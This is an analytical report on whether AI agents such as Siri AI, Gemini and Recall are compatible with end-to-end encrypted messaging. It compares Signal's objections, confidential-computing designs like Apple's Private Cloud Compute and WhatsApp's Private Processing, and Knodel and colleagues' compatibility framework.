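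Apple met its half of the ninth demand in iOS 27.2, with a setting that lets users exclude apps from Siri AI. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) repeats the original request, which accepted that users would lose some features in an excluded app. According to *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, EFF also wants Google to let users turn off notification access and screen reading for individual apps, and Apple to offer an option to use only on-device AI, as Samsung does.

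In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), EFF also welcomes Signal's own measures as a useful new barrier. But EFF's proposal lets Bob choose to exclude Signal from Siri AI, whereas Signal's lets the developers make that choice for everyone who uses the app.

*AI SNITCHES*, an open letter from the digital rights group Fight for the Future to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposes that developers be able to block agents in a way users can't override. Any participant could also ban agents from a private conversation, and an agent would need everyone's consent before sending chat data to a server. Signal doesn't go this far in its own app. Bob can switch off its screenshot protection, although Whittaker warns that this may expose his contacts' messages as well as his own.

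These allies also differ on local processing. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the privacy technologist dkg says that anyone who wants AI in a chat should at least run it on their own equipment. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, likewise find AI less concerning when all the computing happens on the device. But jlund points out that a local model with the right permissions could scan someone's files to build an advertising profile. By Signal's argument, a local agent is still a problem because the app can't control what the agent does with the text.

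### What WhatsApp and Threema say

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, thinks AI and private messaging are compatible. Its engineers acknowledge in *Building private processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that AI on a server normally requires the provider to see the user's request, which conflicts with end-to-end encryption. Their answer is a form of confidential computing that is supposed to let AI summarize messages without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to them. They also made it a principle that the AI features are optional. Nolan reports that Meta stresses its assistant can read only the messages that users explicitly send it.

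This doesn't directly contradict Signal's argument, because Meta is describing AI in its own messenger, where Meta decides what the AI may read. Signal objects to other companies' agents that operate outside the messenger. Whittaker does disagree with Meta about whether the features are worth having. She told Fortune that "no one wants AI in their messaging app," although Nolan notes some interest in translation and summaries.

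WhatsApp has also been testing a way to connect outside agents. According to iGeeksBlog's *WhatsApp may let users connect up to five third-party AI agents*, each agent gets a separate chat without end-to-end encryption and can read only what the user shares there. This gives the agent less access than linking it to the whole account would, and it gives the messenger the kind of boundary that Signal wants operating systems to respect.

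Threema, a Swiss encrypted messenger, shares the concern about Recall but puts some of the responsibility on messenger developers. It describes the fear that simple malware could steal everything Recall has collected, then points out that some messengers' desktop apps have the same weakness because they store messages unencrypted or leave the decryption key in readable form beside the encrypted messages. A neutral operating system would not have protected users from those design mistakes. The first version of Threema's own desktop app never saved message content on disk.

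### Endpoints could always leak

The main objection to Signal's argument is that it describes an old problem. A recipient could always take a screenshot, lose their phone or show the chat to a friend. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* accepts that AI amplifies the risk, but says that "this problem has always been there" and that what matters is whether the other person will respect your privacy. Portnoy and Klosowski also concede that nobody can guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone.

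The objection is stronger when applied to the operating system. Signal has always run on other companies' hardware and system software. Apple and Google could always have read its messages on the device, so strictly speaking, Signal's guarantee was never independent of them. It combined a promise about Signal's own code with a reasonable expectation about everyone else's.

Signal's supporters can reply that the expectation made the promise useful. While operating systems generally left message contents alone, Alice mostly had to worry about Bob's judgment and the security of his phone. Supporters can argue that agents differ from the older leaks in their scale, their defaults, and their capture of messages nobody chose to share. The evidence for these three factual claims is uneven.

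Scale matters because one device can expose a whole group. Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, gives the example of a family chat that stops being private when Uncle Dieter has his assistant summarize it. If a share *p* of people use an agent this way, and they do so independently of each other, the chance that at least one of the other people in a chat of *n* does is:

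$$1 - (1-p)^{n-1}$$

| People in the chat | 1% use such an agent | 10% use such an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 6 | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

The shares are invented, and friends tend to have similar habits, which would usually lower the figures for groups. But the figures illustrate why Alice can't protect a large chat by being careful herself. The actual share is unknown. Siri AI and Gemini's automatic screen reading still work only on some devices or in some languages. They could reach a huge number of phones, but availability doesn't show how often people use them on private chats.

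The claim about defaults is harder to assess. Dormann found that iOS 27 has no single switch for turning off Apple Intelligence, and described Siri AI as the default in its settings. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* refers to users who "choose to enable Siri AI". Both could be right, since Dormann was looking at a page that controls which version of Siri a device allows, and a device can allow a feature without turning it on. Recall is now off until the user enables it. Google, by contrast, has removed the tap that users once needed before Gemini read the screen. The evidence doesn't show that agents generally read private chats by default, although some companies are reducing the number of steps before they can.

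There is better evidence that agents capture messages without anyone choosing them individually. Recall does this by design, every few seconds. Assistants that wait for a request are a less obvious case. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's plugin for Apple's Messages app reads conversations only when a request specifically seeks information from them. A critic named Walsh compared giving ChatGPT this access to installing spyware, because the encryption stays intact while other software reads the messages. The comparison is unfair because the user deliberately installed the tool, but asking for one fact still doesn't determine which messages the agent reads. When Bob asks what time dinner starts, the agent may also read Farid's message about his separation.

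Agents have also read Signal messages in practice. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* (Starks, 2026) refers to reports that Meta's Muse was able to access and read Signal messages. Smalley writes that Muse "broke into" Signal conversations, but that phrase is probably too strong if Muse used permissions its users had granted, as Whittaker describes.

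Cloud backups also copy whole conversations automatically, so the problem is not entirely new. But Apple and Google let developers exclude an app's files from the phone's backup, and Signal has used that option to keep its messages out. Its guarantee still depended on the operating system honoring the exclusion, but Signal could make that choice for all its users. It is asking for a similar option for agents.

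## The operating system makers' case: private processing and user choice

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta maintain that people can use AI on private data and still keep it private. They argue that people want help with tasks that cross several apps, and that an agent providing this help works for someone who can already read the messages. The companies rely on engineering to keep the text from everyone else, including, in the best designs, the companies themselves. If the engineering works, Bob's assistant can read Alice's message without anyone learning anything Bob couldn't have found by scrolling through his messages.

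### Help for the device owner

When Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026, one of its examples was finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. Bob may remember that Maria suggested a place, but not when or in which chat. An assistant can find the recommendation for him only if it can read his messages.

Green is worried about these agents, but he explains their appeal well in *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He imagines a business dinner for six. Someone has to find out when the guests are free and what they can't eat, choose a restaurant with a free table, book it and send the invitations. Most of the necessary facts are in earlier messages. Typing them into an assistant would take about as long as planning the dinner, so the most useful assistant is the one that already has access to them.

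The companies also point to user control. Meta's AI features in WhatsApp and Microsoft's Recall are optional, Apple now lets users exclude apps from Siri AI, and people can take over from Gemini during screen automation. Apple adds that its software tries to select only the data a request needs before passing any to a model. When Bob asks about Saturday's dinner, the software should select Chen's message about the time and not Farid's message about his separation. Apple's privacy notice includes no figures for how often the selection succeeds.

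All of these choices are Bob's. Meta comes closest to giving Alice one too, with WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting, which people can use to keep messages out of features such as mentioning Meta AI in a chat. But the setting governs Meta's own AI, not an agent that reads the screen from outside WhatsApp.

### What can stay on the device

A company can't read text that never reaches its servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that keeping data only on users' devices leaves attackers no central point to target. It adds that researchers can inspect the device's software and that Apple has no special access to the device.

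Siri AI's search index and its tools for acting in apps work on the device. The models are split between the device and servers. Apple describes five:

| Model | Where it runs | Size or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | General server model |
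| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA chips | "Agentic tool use and complex reasoning" |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a conventional model needs all of them in working memory. Even compressed to four bits each, 20 billion parameters would fill 10 gigabytes. Apple requires at least 12 gigabytes of memory on the iPads and Macs that run this model, and other software needs some of that memory too. Apple therefore keeps the full model in slower flash storage and loads only the parts that suit the prompt. Older supported phones, such as the iPhone 15 Pro, don't get this model.

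The last row of the table matters most for private messages, because Apple assigns the multi-step errands that make Siri AI an agent to its largest server model. On-device processing therefore protects simpler requests better than the ones that worry Signal most. Apple's published evaluations don't compare the device models with the server models, so they don't show how much capability Siri AI would lose if it ran only on the phone. That would be useful to know because EFF wants an on-device-only option, which Apple doesn't offer.

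Local processing doesn't answer Signal's objection because, as Whittaker points out, a copy in a local database is also outside the app's control. Microsoft has had to respond to this objection more than any other company.

### Recall before and after the backlash

The first version of Recall was insecure even though it stored its snapshots on the user's PC. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, it left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files. Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default. A tool called TotalRecall then showed how easily another program could collect what Recall had stored.

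In Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, published in June 2024, the company announced changes, and it soon withdrew Recall from that month's launch altogether. The redesigned version works differently in several ways:

- **Opt-in:** Recall saves nothing unless the user turns it on during setup or later.
- **Authentication:** The user has to enroll in Windows Hello, which recognizes a face, fingerprint or PIN, and has to prove they are present before viewing or searching snapshots.
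- **Encryption:** Windows encrypts the snapshots and the search index, and decrypts snapshots only when the user authenticates.
- **Isolation:** A security chip guards the encryption keys. The services that handle snapshots run in enclaves, areas of memory shielded from the rest of Windows. Microsoft's David Weston told SecurityWeek that users can also remove Recall completely.
- **Filtering:** Recall tries not to save snapshots containing passwords, card numbers or national ID numbers, and users can exclude apps and websites.

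Microsoft released this version for Copilot+ PCs, its newer AI-capable computers, in April 2025. In 2026, according to a timeline by Voss, a successor to TotalRecall targeted a Windows process that Recall uses. Weston replied that April that this was "not a bypass" of the protections.

Recall's redesign was a large improvement. A thief who copies the files now gets encrypted data, and Recall stays off unless the user turns it on. But the filter detects things like card numbers, so it would miss a sentence about a biopsy. Signal complained about Recall a month after the general release, so it was objecting to the improved version.

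### How a server can process text its operator can't read

Larger models have to run on servers, and a model can't summarize encrypted text. Apple's engineers concede that for these requests, "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option". With confidential computing, the server decrypts the text inside protected hardware called a trusted execution environment.

Bob's phone needs some way to check that it is talking to such a server and not to an ordinary one. Leaving out some details, the process goes like this:

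1. The company records a fingerprint of its server software in a public log. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. When a server starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it actually loads.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing that fingerprint and the server's public key. This is called attestation.
4. Bob's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
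5. The phone encrypts the request so that only that server can decrypt it. The machines that pass it along see ciphertext.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and discards the data.

WhatsApp's version also includes a random number from the phone, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. Let *s* be the server's software, *H(s)* its fingerprint, *k* the server's public key, *r* the random number, σ the hardware's signature and *L* the public log. The phone sends the request only if:

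$$\text{Verify}(\sigma;\, H(s), k, r) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad H(s) \in L$$

The first condition shows that genuine hardware is running *s* and holds the matching private key, and the second shows that the company has publicly committed to *s*. Neither shows that *s* handles messages properly, so outside researchers still have to examine the software.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) follows this pattern. Apple began with servers that use its own chips and a cut-down version of its operating system. It removed the tools that administrators normally use to log in remotely or inspect a running machine, since anyone with those tools could have read users' requests. It also left out general-purpose logging, and only measurements Apple has specified in advance can leave the server.

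Apple calls its data handling stateless, meaning that nothing from a request should remain after the answer. The server deletes the data when it finishes. In case something is left behind by mistake, the server also regularly recycles its memory and generates a new random encryption key for its storage at every restart. It never saves the old key, so anything left on the storage volume becomes unreadable.

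Apple also tries to prevent an attacker from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. In a hypothetical example, if each request were encrypted for 10 of 1,000 servers, an attacker who had broken into one server could decrypt about 1% of requests and couldn't choose whose.

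Apple committed to publishing the software image of every production build and tools for running a simulated PCC server on a Mac. Researchers can therefore look for hidden logging themselves, and Apple pays for important findings. But Apple can publish an image up to 90 days after the build enters the log, so phones may trust a build before outsiders can inspect it.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google's data centers, where AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The servers there combine NVIDIA and Intel chips with Google's Titan security chip. Apple still has to approve all PCC software, and it keeps a ledger of the machines. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work for Google, write that the platform meets Apple's goals for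 security and transparency.

Apple said at the time that it would phase in the full protections for this part of PCC over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year, and that the companies hadn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they were using. During the preview, Apple was therefore sending its most demanding requests to the newest and least documented part of the system.

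### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a similar system for features such as summaries of unread messages. The system runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Cloudflare maintains the log of fingerprints, and Fastly operates the relay that hides users' addresses from Meta. Some features later send requests directly to the chosen server, which may reveal the user's address to Meta, but not the contents of the requests.

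The server has no database and keeps none of the conversation, so Bob's phone has to send it again if he asks a follow-up question. The model's temporary cache lasts only as long as the request.

Meta is less open than Apple about its software. It releases the programs to "eligible researchers" but withholds the models and the system prompts, which are standing instructions for how a model should behave, though it logs their fingerprints. Those researchers can check whether the code sends messages somewhere it shouldn't, but they can't read what Meta has told the model to do with them. Meta responds that nothing it withholds contains executable code.

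Users can turn on reports that list the messages their phone sent to Private Processing and the attestation for each server. Few people will check a chain of certificates, but a researcher could do it with their own account.

The security firm Trail of Bits tested the design before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity. In one, the server took its fingerprint before loading some settings. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have seen a valid fingerprint. In another, the attestation didn't yet include the random number. An attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

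Meta fixed both. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits concluded that these were implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the basic idea, but that other companies were likely to make them too. The audit supports Meta's claim that the approach can work, but it also shows that every check on Bob's phone can pass even when the privacy guarantee has failed.

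### What users still have to trust

Meta says Private Processing is meant to preserve the level of privacy that E2EE provides, but that it uses "different technology which requires different security guarantees". With E2EE, a user has to trust the two devices and the mathematics of the encryption. Perfect Forward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists some of the other parties that users of private processing systems have to trust, including the hardware manufacturer, the outside network operators and whatever monitors the service for abuse.

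The hardware maker is the most important of them, because attestation is only as reliable as the keys that sign it. Meta's threat model excludes attacks in which its hardware suppliers collude. Physical access is another weak point, because the memory on the NVIDIA chips Meta uses isn't encrypted, and neither are the links between chips when a model needs several. Meta relies partly on how hard it is to tap such fast connections, and partly on ordinary data center security.

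Users also trust the company that wrote the phone's operating system. The operating system selects which text to send and runs the checks that are supposed to keep the company honest. Whittaker's objection that the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee is strongest here.

The companies' designs answer part of this concern by making secret changes much harder, which is a valuable protection. Under an ordinary privacy policy, Apple could start logging requests without anyone outside the company knowing. With PCC, it would first have to put the changed software in the public log, or phones would refuse to use it. Meta similarly requires that any attempt to weaken Private Processing either stops data from being sent or becomes publicly discoverable.

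Apple says that it "retains complete control over PCC software", so it could still openly release a version that keeps more data. Researchers would presumably notice, but Signal couldn't veto the change. Signal can also change its own app, and its users rely on the same kind of outside scrutiny to catch a bad update. But Alice chose Signal, and she had no say in which company made Bob's phone.

### When the agent has to look something up

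Confidential computing protects a message while a model works on it. In his Cryptography Engineering post, Green grants that it is "probably good enough" to keep Apple and Google from seeing that data. He thinks the problem starts when the agent has to communicate with anything else. To find a restaurant for six, it might send a search engine or a more powerful AI model a list of thirty facts about the guests. The recipient would learn those facts even if the protected server worked perfectly. Green argues that privacy then depends on what the agent decides to share.

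WhatsApp's web search shows how a company might limit this. When a request needs current information, a model inside the protected hardware writes a search query from the user's prompt and "relevant conversation context". The query then goes in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search provider. Meta doesn't link the query to the user's identity, caps it at 100 characters, and allows at most five queries per prompt. Users can see the exact wording or turn web search off.

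These limits rule out sending a whole chat, but a single query could hold a message like "The biopsy came back clear" several times over. Meta relies on instructing the model to leave out anything the search doesn't need. Meta states in its threat model that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the web search described in the same document.

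Siri AI can also search the web for current information. Apple covers these searches in a separate privacy notice, so its promises about PCC may not apply to them.

### Which requests leave the device

Bob can find out only part of this from his screen.

| What Bob uses | Where the text goes | How he can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's ranking of notifications | Nowhere; a model on the device does it | Apple's documentation |
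| Siri AI, simpler request | Stays on the device or goes to PCC | A report he can export afterward |
| Siri AI, multi-step task | Probably PCC on Google Cloud | The same report |
| Siri AI with an outside extension such as ChatGPT | The outside company | The same report |
| Gemini, question about the screen | Google's servers | Google's documentation |
| Recall | Stays on the PC | Recall's settings |
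| WhatsApp summary | Private Processing | A notice in the app, and an optional report |

To use Apple's report, Bob has to choose in his settings how much time it should cover, then export a file. Apple warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID was temporarily disabled. Even for requests that PCC handles, Apple may record their approximate size, the features involved and how long they took, but not their contents.

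Siri's history gives Bob some reason to check. Magid (2025), a researcher at Lumia Security, found that when the older Siri sent dictated WhatsApp and iMessage texts to Apple, they went to servers outside PCC. Siri and Apple Intelligence had separate privacy policies, so two similar requests could fall under different rules. A Siri notice from February 2026 lets Apple keep transcripts for up to two years, under a random identifier that isn't tied to the user's account. The finding and the notice both predate Siri AI, and Apple may since have moved these requests to PCC, but they show that a promise about PCC covers only the requests sent there.

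Google makes a weaker promise than Apple about screen reading. Perfect Forward lists Google among the companies that already run a private AI cloud, but Google still collects the screen content that Gemini reads. For these requests, Google asks users to rely on its policies and their own settings, whereas Apple says it has designed its system so that it can't see what users send. If Bob asks Gemini about Alice's message, he can't check what Google does with it.

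## The conditional view: when AI processing is compatible with end-to-end encryption

Signal objects to agents reading its chats wherever the agent runs, while Apple and Meta maintain that protected servers can handle private messages safely. In March 2025, Knodel and colleagues at New York University and Cornell took a position between these two. They think AI features and E2EE can coexist under certain conditions. A model that runs entirely on a participant's device can meet those conditions. A model on a company's server could meet them in theory, but the only method that would allow it needed far too much computation to be practical, and they don't think protected hardware qualifies. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Green called their paper fantastic, though he disagrees with some of its conclusions.

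### Who counts as a third party

The conditions depend on a few definitions:

- A third party to a message is anyone who is neither its sender nor an intended recipient. The messaging company is a third party, and so is any company it hires to process data.
- E2EE content is whatever a provider states or implies that E2EE protects, together with anything derived from it except its length.
- Endpoint-local processing happens entirely on the user's physical device. A private area on a cloud server doesn't qualify, even if only one user has access to it.
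- A shared model is one that people outside the conversation can query, or that learns from their queries. A per-user model answers one user and learns only from that user.

If Alice asks a cloud assistant about tonight's weather, the company that runs it is not a third party to her question, because she addressed the question to the company. This exception doesn't cover other content sent along with a question. Suppose Bob asks what time dinner starts, and his assistant uploads five messages from the group chat with his question. The messages are still E2EE content, and the company is still a third party to them.

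### From strict E2EE to no E2EE

Knodel and colleagues sort apps into five categories:

| Category | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict E2EE | No third party sees or uses E2EE content under any settings | No major app |
| 2. E2EE in current practice | The same, apart from small convenience features that each user can turn off | Signal, WhatsApp |
| 3. E2EE with opt-out | Some settings give full protection, but E2EE is off by default or users can turn it off | Zoom |
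| 4. E2EE options available | E2EE covers limited features, and no setting extends it to all the main content | Telegram |
| 5. No E2EE | Everything else, including apps that use only other kinds of encryption | |

The small exceptions in Category 2, called caveat features, expose "strictly limited" types or amounts of content to make an app more convenient, as Signal's link previews do. Knodel and colleagues set no numerical limit, but they wouldn't accept a feature that exposed most of someone's messages. Their WhatsApp example, a backup without end-to-end encryption, fits poorly with this because it can contain an entire chat history.

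AI assistants are not caveat features, since they may process large amounts of content. An app that adds an assistant incompatible with E2EE therefore drops out of the first two categories:

- It falls to Category 3 if the assistant is off by default, or if users can turn it off for the whole app.
- It falls to Category 4 if the assistant is on by default and users can turn it off only in particular places, such as individual chats.
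- It falls to Category 5 if users can't turn the assistant off.

By this rule, WhatsApp's Private Processing would apparently move WhatsApp from Category 2 to Category 3, even though its AI features are optional. The rule is strict because the categories are meant to capture a social benefit of encryption as well as a technical one. When an app protects everybody's chats by default, using it attracts no attention, whereas an app popular mainly with one political group can reveal its users' views even if nobody reads their messages. Knodel and colleagues consider the greatest risk to be that people can no longer assume they have E2EE and it becomes "merely a bonus feature".

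### Where the model runs

Knodel and colleagues first ask where an assistant's model runs. If it runs off the device, they ask whether the server handles readable text and, if not, whether cryptography or hardware protects the text. Finally, if the model learns from messages, they ask whether it serves one user or many. They consider an assistant that fails at any stage incompatible with end-to-end encryption.

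| Configuration | Compatible with E2EE? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a participant's device | Yes | No third party receives the messages |
| Server that computes on encrypted text | In principle | The server handles only ciphertext |
| Server with trusted hardware | No, though safer than an ordinary server | The protection depends on hardware |
| Ordinary server | No | The operator can read the messages |
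| Any shared model trained on messages | No | Outsiders can query something derived from them |

The second configuration uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Let *m* be the chat, *f* the model's computation, such as writing a summary, and *k* a secret key on Bob's phone. Then:

$$\text{Dec}_k\big(\text{Eval}(f, \text{Enc}_k(m))\big) = f(m)$$

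Bob's phone encrypts the chat. The server runs the model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted summary that only Bob's phone can decrypt. The server never has the chat or the summary in plaintext, so this meets even the strict definition of confidentiality.

The obstacle is cost. Zama, a company that develops FHE, estimated in early 2025 or before that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word, or $250,000 for a 50-word summary. Even a millionfold reduction since then would leave the price at half a cent per word.

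Trusted hardware is affordable, and companies already use it. Knodel and colleagues accept that it is a substantial improvement over an ordinary server but don't consider it E2EE, because its protection depends on hardware and not only on mathematics. The mathematical problems behind encryption have withstood decades of attempts to solve them. Researchers have studied trusted hardware for less time and keep finding practical attacks, some of which nobody knows how to prevent completely.

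Even without an AI server, E2EE depends on hardware, since a flaw in Bob's phone can expose his messages. The server adds another set of companies and components that can fail. The problems that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system also support keeping the two labels separate, because the server could have leaked messages without anyone breaking the encryption.

### Why training is a separate problem

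Even FHE doesn't make it acceptable to train a shared model on private messages. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, occasionally word for word, and attackers can try to extract those parts. Knodel and colleagues also object that even if nobody extracts anything, a model's answers depend on its parameters, which depend on the data that trained it. If Alice's message is in that data, a stranger who queries the model receives something derived from her message.

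Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one item. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ by one message, *M* the training procedure, and *S* any set of models it might produce. The procedure has to satisfy:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Here ε is the privacy loss the developer is willing to accept. E2EE allows none, so ε would have to be zero. The two probabilities must then be equal, so adding or removing Alice's message makes no difference to the result. The same applies to every other message, so training on the messages would be pointless because the developer would get the same model by leaving them all out.

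Other techniques have similar problems. A developer could remove sensitive text before training, but E2EE protects every message, whether it contains a dinner plan or a biopsy result. Federated learning keeps messages on people's phones but sends out model updates derived from them. Multi-party computation lets several parties train a model together without showing each other their data, but the trained model still depends on everyone's data.

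A per-user model avoids this problem if the company keeps each user's data strictly separate, but keeping a separate copy of a large model for every user would be expensive. An assistant can instead look up relevant messages on the user's device and give them to a general model for one request, without changing the model. If that model runs on a server, the assistant must still meet the requirements for server processing.

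### The four recommendations

From this analysis, Knodel and colleagues derive four recommendations:

1. **Training:** Training a shared model on E2EE content is never compatible with E2EE.
2. **Processing:** Other AI processing may be compatible, but only if developers
   - (a) give priority to processing on the user's device wherever possible, and
   - (b) when the model runs elsewhere, ensure that (i) no third party can see or use any E2EE content without breaking the encryption, and (ii) each user's content serves only that user's requests.
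3. **Disclosure:** A messaging provider shouldn't claim to offer E2EE without qualification if, by default, any third party uses E2EE content from any conversation.
4. **Opt-in consent:** AI assistants in E2EE systems should generally stay off until the user turns them on.

Both parts of 2(b) have to hold. A company that keeps nothing and answers only Bob's question still fails if it can read the messages. Condition (i) seems to require a server to use content that it can't see. Knodel and colleagues give FHE as an example of how to do this in their conference slides, which repeat the same four recommendations.

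Under condition (ii), a message Alice sends to Bob evidently counts as his content as well as hers, since the paper accepts processing whose results go only to a message's sender and intended recipients. Bob's assistant can therefore use the message to answer him, but the company can't use it for its own purposes or for other users. The company couldn't even count how many people ask about medical appointments, because the count would serve the company and not the person asking.

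Disclosing an exception to end-to-end encryption in a footnote or the terms of service isn't enough. Knodel and colleagues criticize a screen that WhatsApp showed in November 2024 to people opening a chat with Meta AI. It said that "personal messages" remained end-to-end encrypted, which could lead people to think the Meta AI chat was too. The researchers wanted WhatsApp to state plainly that it wasn't and that Meta would receive what people wrote there.

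As worded, the third recommendation would let a messenger keep advertising E2EE without qualification if it added a server-based assistant that was off by default. But the assistant would put the messenger in Category 3, and Knodel and colleagues write elsewhere that apps in Categories 3 to 5 need to qualify the claim. They probably intend the stricter reading, since they explain that the recommendation rules out unqualified claims wherever an app doesn't achieve E2EE confidentiality.

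The fourth recommendation is that companies should ask for consent to each feature separately, make consent as easy to withdraw as to give, and ask again after a reasonable time. Leaving assistants off by default also lets people who never look at their settings keep the protection they already had.

### Applying the conditions to three current systems

Knodel and colleagues tested their recommendations on Apple Intelligence as of early 2025. Its on-device models met the conditions for training and processing, but Apple had begun turning the system on by default, contrary to the fourth recommendation. Private Cloud Compute met the training condition but not the processing condition. Requests that Siri passed to ChatGPT also failed the processing condition, and OpenAI could train on them if users had logged in to ChatGPT and kept its default settings.

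The verdicts below are this report's own, reached by applying the same conditions to what is known about three systems of late 2026. The third is a generic installed agent, because such agents differ in where they send screenshots and what happens to the screenshots there.

| Condition | Recall | Siri AI using Private Cloud Compute | Installed agent sending screenshots to an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
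| 1. No shared model trained on messages | Met while snapshots stay on the PC | Met, if the servers work as Apple describes | Depends on company policy |
| 2(a). On the device where possible | Met | Partly met | Not met if a local model could do the task |
| 2(b)(i). No third party can see or use content | Doesn't apply | Not met | Not met |
| 2(b)(ii). Content serves only its user's requests | Doesn't apply | Met, with a possible exception | Depends on company policy |
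| 3. Qualified claims about E2EE | Not needed | Needed if cloud processing is the default | Needed, but the messenger may not know |
| 4. Off until the user opts in | Met | Unclear | Met if setup asks about this use specifically |

Recall does surprisingly well under the framework from Knodel and colleagues, because Microsoft made it local and opt-in. They therefore largely accept a feature that Signal fought to keep out of its app. This is their clearest disagreement with Whittaker, who argues, according to The Next Web, that agents with near-total access to people's digital lives are structurally incompatible with E2EE. Knodel and colleagues instead give great weight to whether the text leaves the device.

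Recall also shows a gap in the second recommendation. The rule that content may serve only its user's requests applies to models that run off the device, so a local agent could use Alice's messages to build an advertising profile of Bob, the danger jlund described, without breaking the rule as written. It would break the conditions only when the profile, or something derived from it, left the computer. Extending the rule to local models would close this gap.

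Like its predecessor, Siri AI fails condition 2(b)(i) because it relies on protected hardware, in both Apple's and Google's data centers. The possible exception to 2(b)(ii) is in Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, a notice from before iOS 27. Apple may store all requests from people who enable the ChatGPT extension and also agree to help improve Siri. If the notice still applies, Apple could use any message text in those requests for product development as well as to serve the user.

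Apple's public statements are less careful than its security documents. In Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, describes users' requests as "never accessible to anyone". He doesn't claim that Apple offers E2EE, so the statement doesn't strictly violate the third recommendation. But Knodel and colleagues wanted Apple to tell users prominently, including those who had turned Apple Intelligence off, when its cloud processing removed a chat's E2EE protection.

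The installed agent does worst because the company running the server can read the screenshots. Company policy then determines how they are used. Google's handling of Gemini's WhatsApp connection is a useful comparison, although Gemini on Android is an OS-level agent. EFF found that Google used people's Gemini activity to train its products by default. If people turned the history off, Google still stored their messages briefly, and apparently only its own policy kept it from using them. Agents that operate other apps are also becoming more common on desktop computers. *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google began bringing this ability to Gemini on Macs in November 2026.

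### When the messenger never integrated the agent

Knodel and colleagues were thinking mainly of assistants that companies build into encrypted messaging services. *AI Assistants*, a shorter account of the same work by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, raises concerns about the trend of messaging apps advertising E2EE and then adding AI features. The analysis of Apple Intelligence went beyond assistants built into messaging services, but as Knodel and colleagues understood it, Apple's AI could then use content from another company's app only if the app's developers had integrated it. Signal could decline to do so, but declining is no longer enough now that Siri AI and Gemini can read the screen.

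The definitions still apply here. Signal promises to protect Alice's message, so the message is E2EE content whichever program reads it, and Apple or an agent's developer becomes a third party on receiving it. The duties are harder to apply, because Signal can't disclose processing it can't detect or set the defaults of another company's agent. The agent's developer would have to take on those duties. Knodel and colleagues moved toward this by asking Apple to explain when other companies' apps lose their E2EE protection.

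The five categories work less well. Applied literally, the demotion rule could move Signal to Category 3 because of a decision Apple made. Rating a conversation, including every device in it, would make more sense than rating the app. A six-person chat would then get the rating of its least protected device. That rating would describe Alice's situation accurately, but she would have no way to find it out.

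Knodel and colleagues also argue that an integrated assistant is more worrying than Bob pasting a chat into ChatGPT. Pasting is one person's deliberate act, whereas integrating an assistant breaks the provider's promise and makes disclosure routine. With an OS-level agent from another company, the messenger hasn't broken its promise, but disclosure can become routine across every app on the phone. An installed agent falls between these cases because Bob chose it deliberately, as he would choose to paste something, but he doesn't choose each message it sends.

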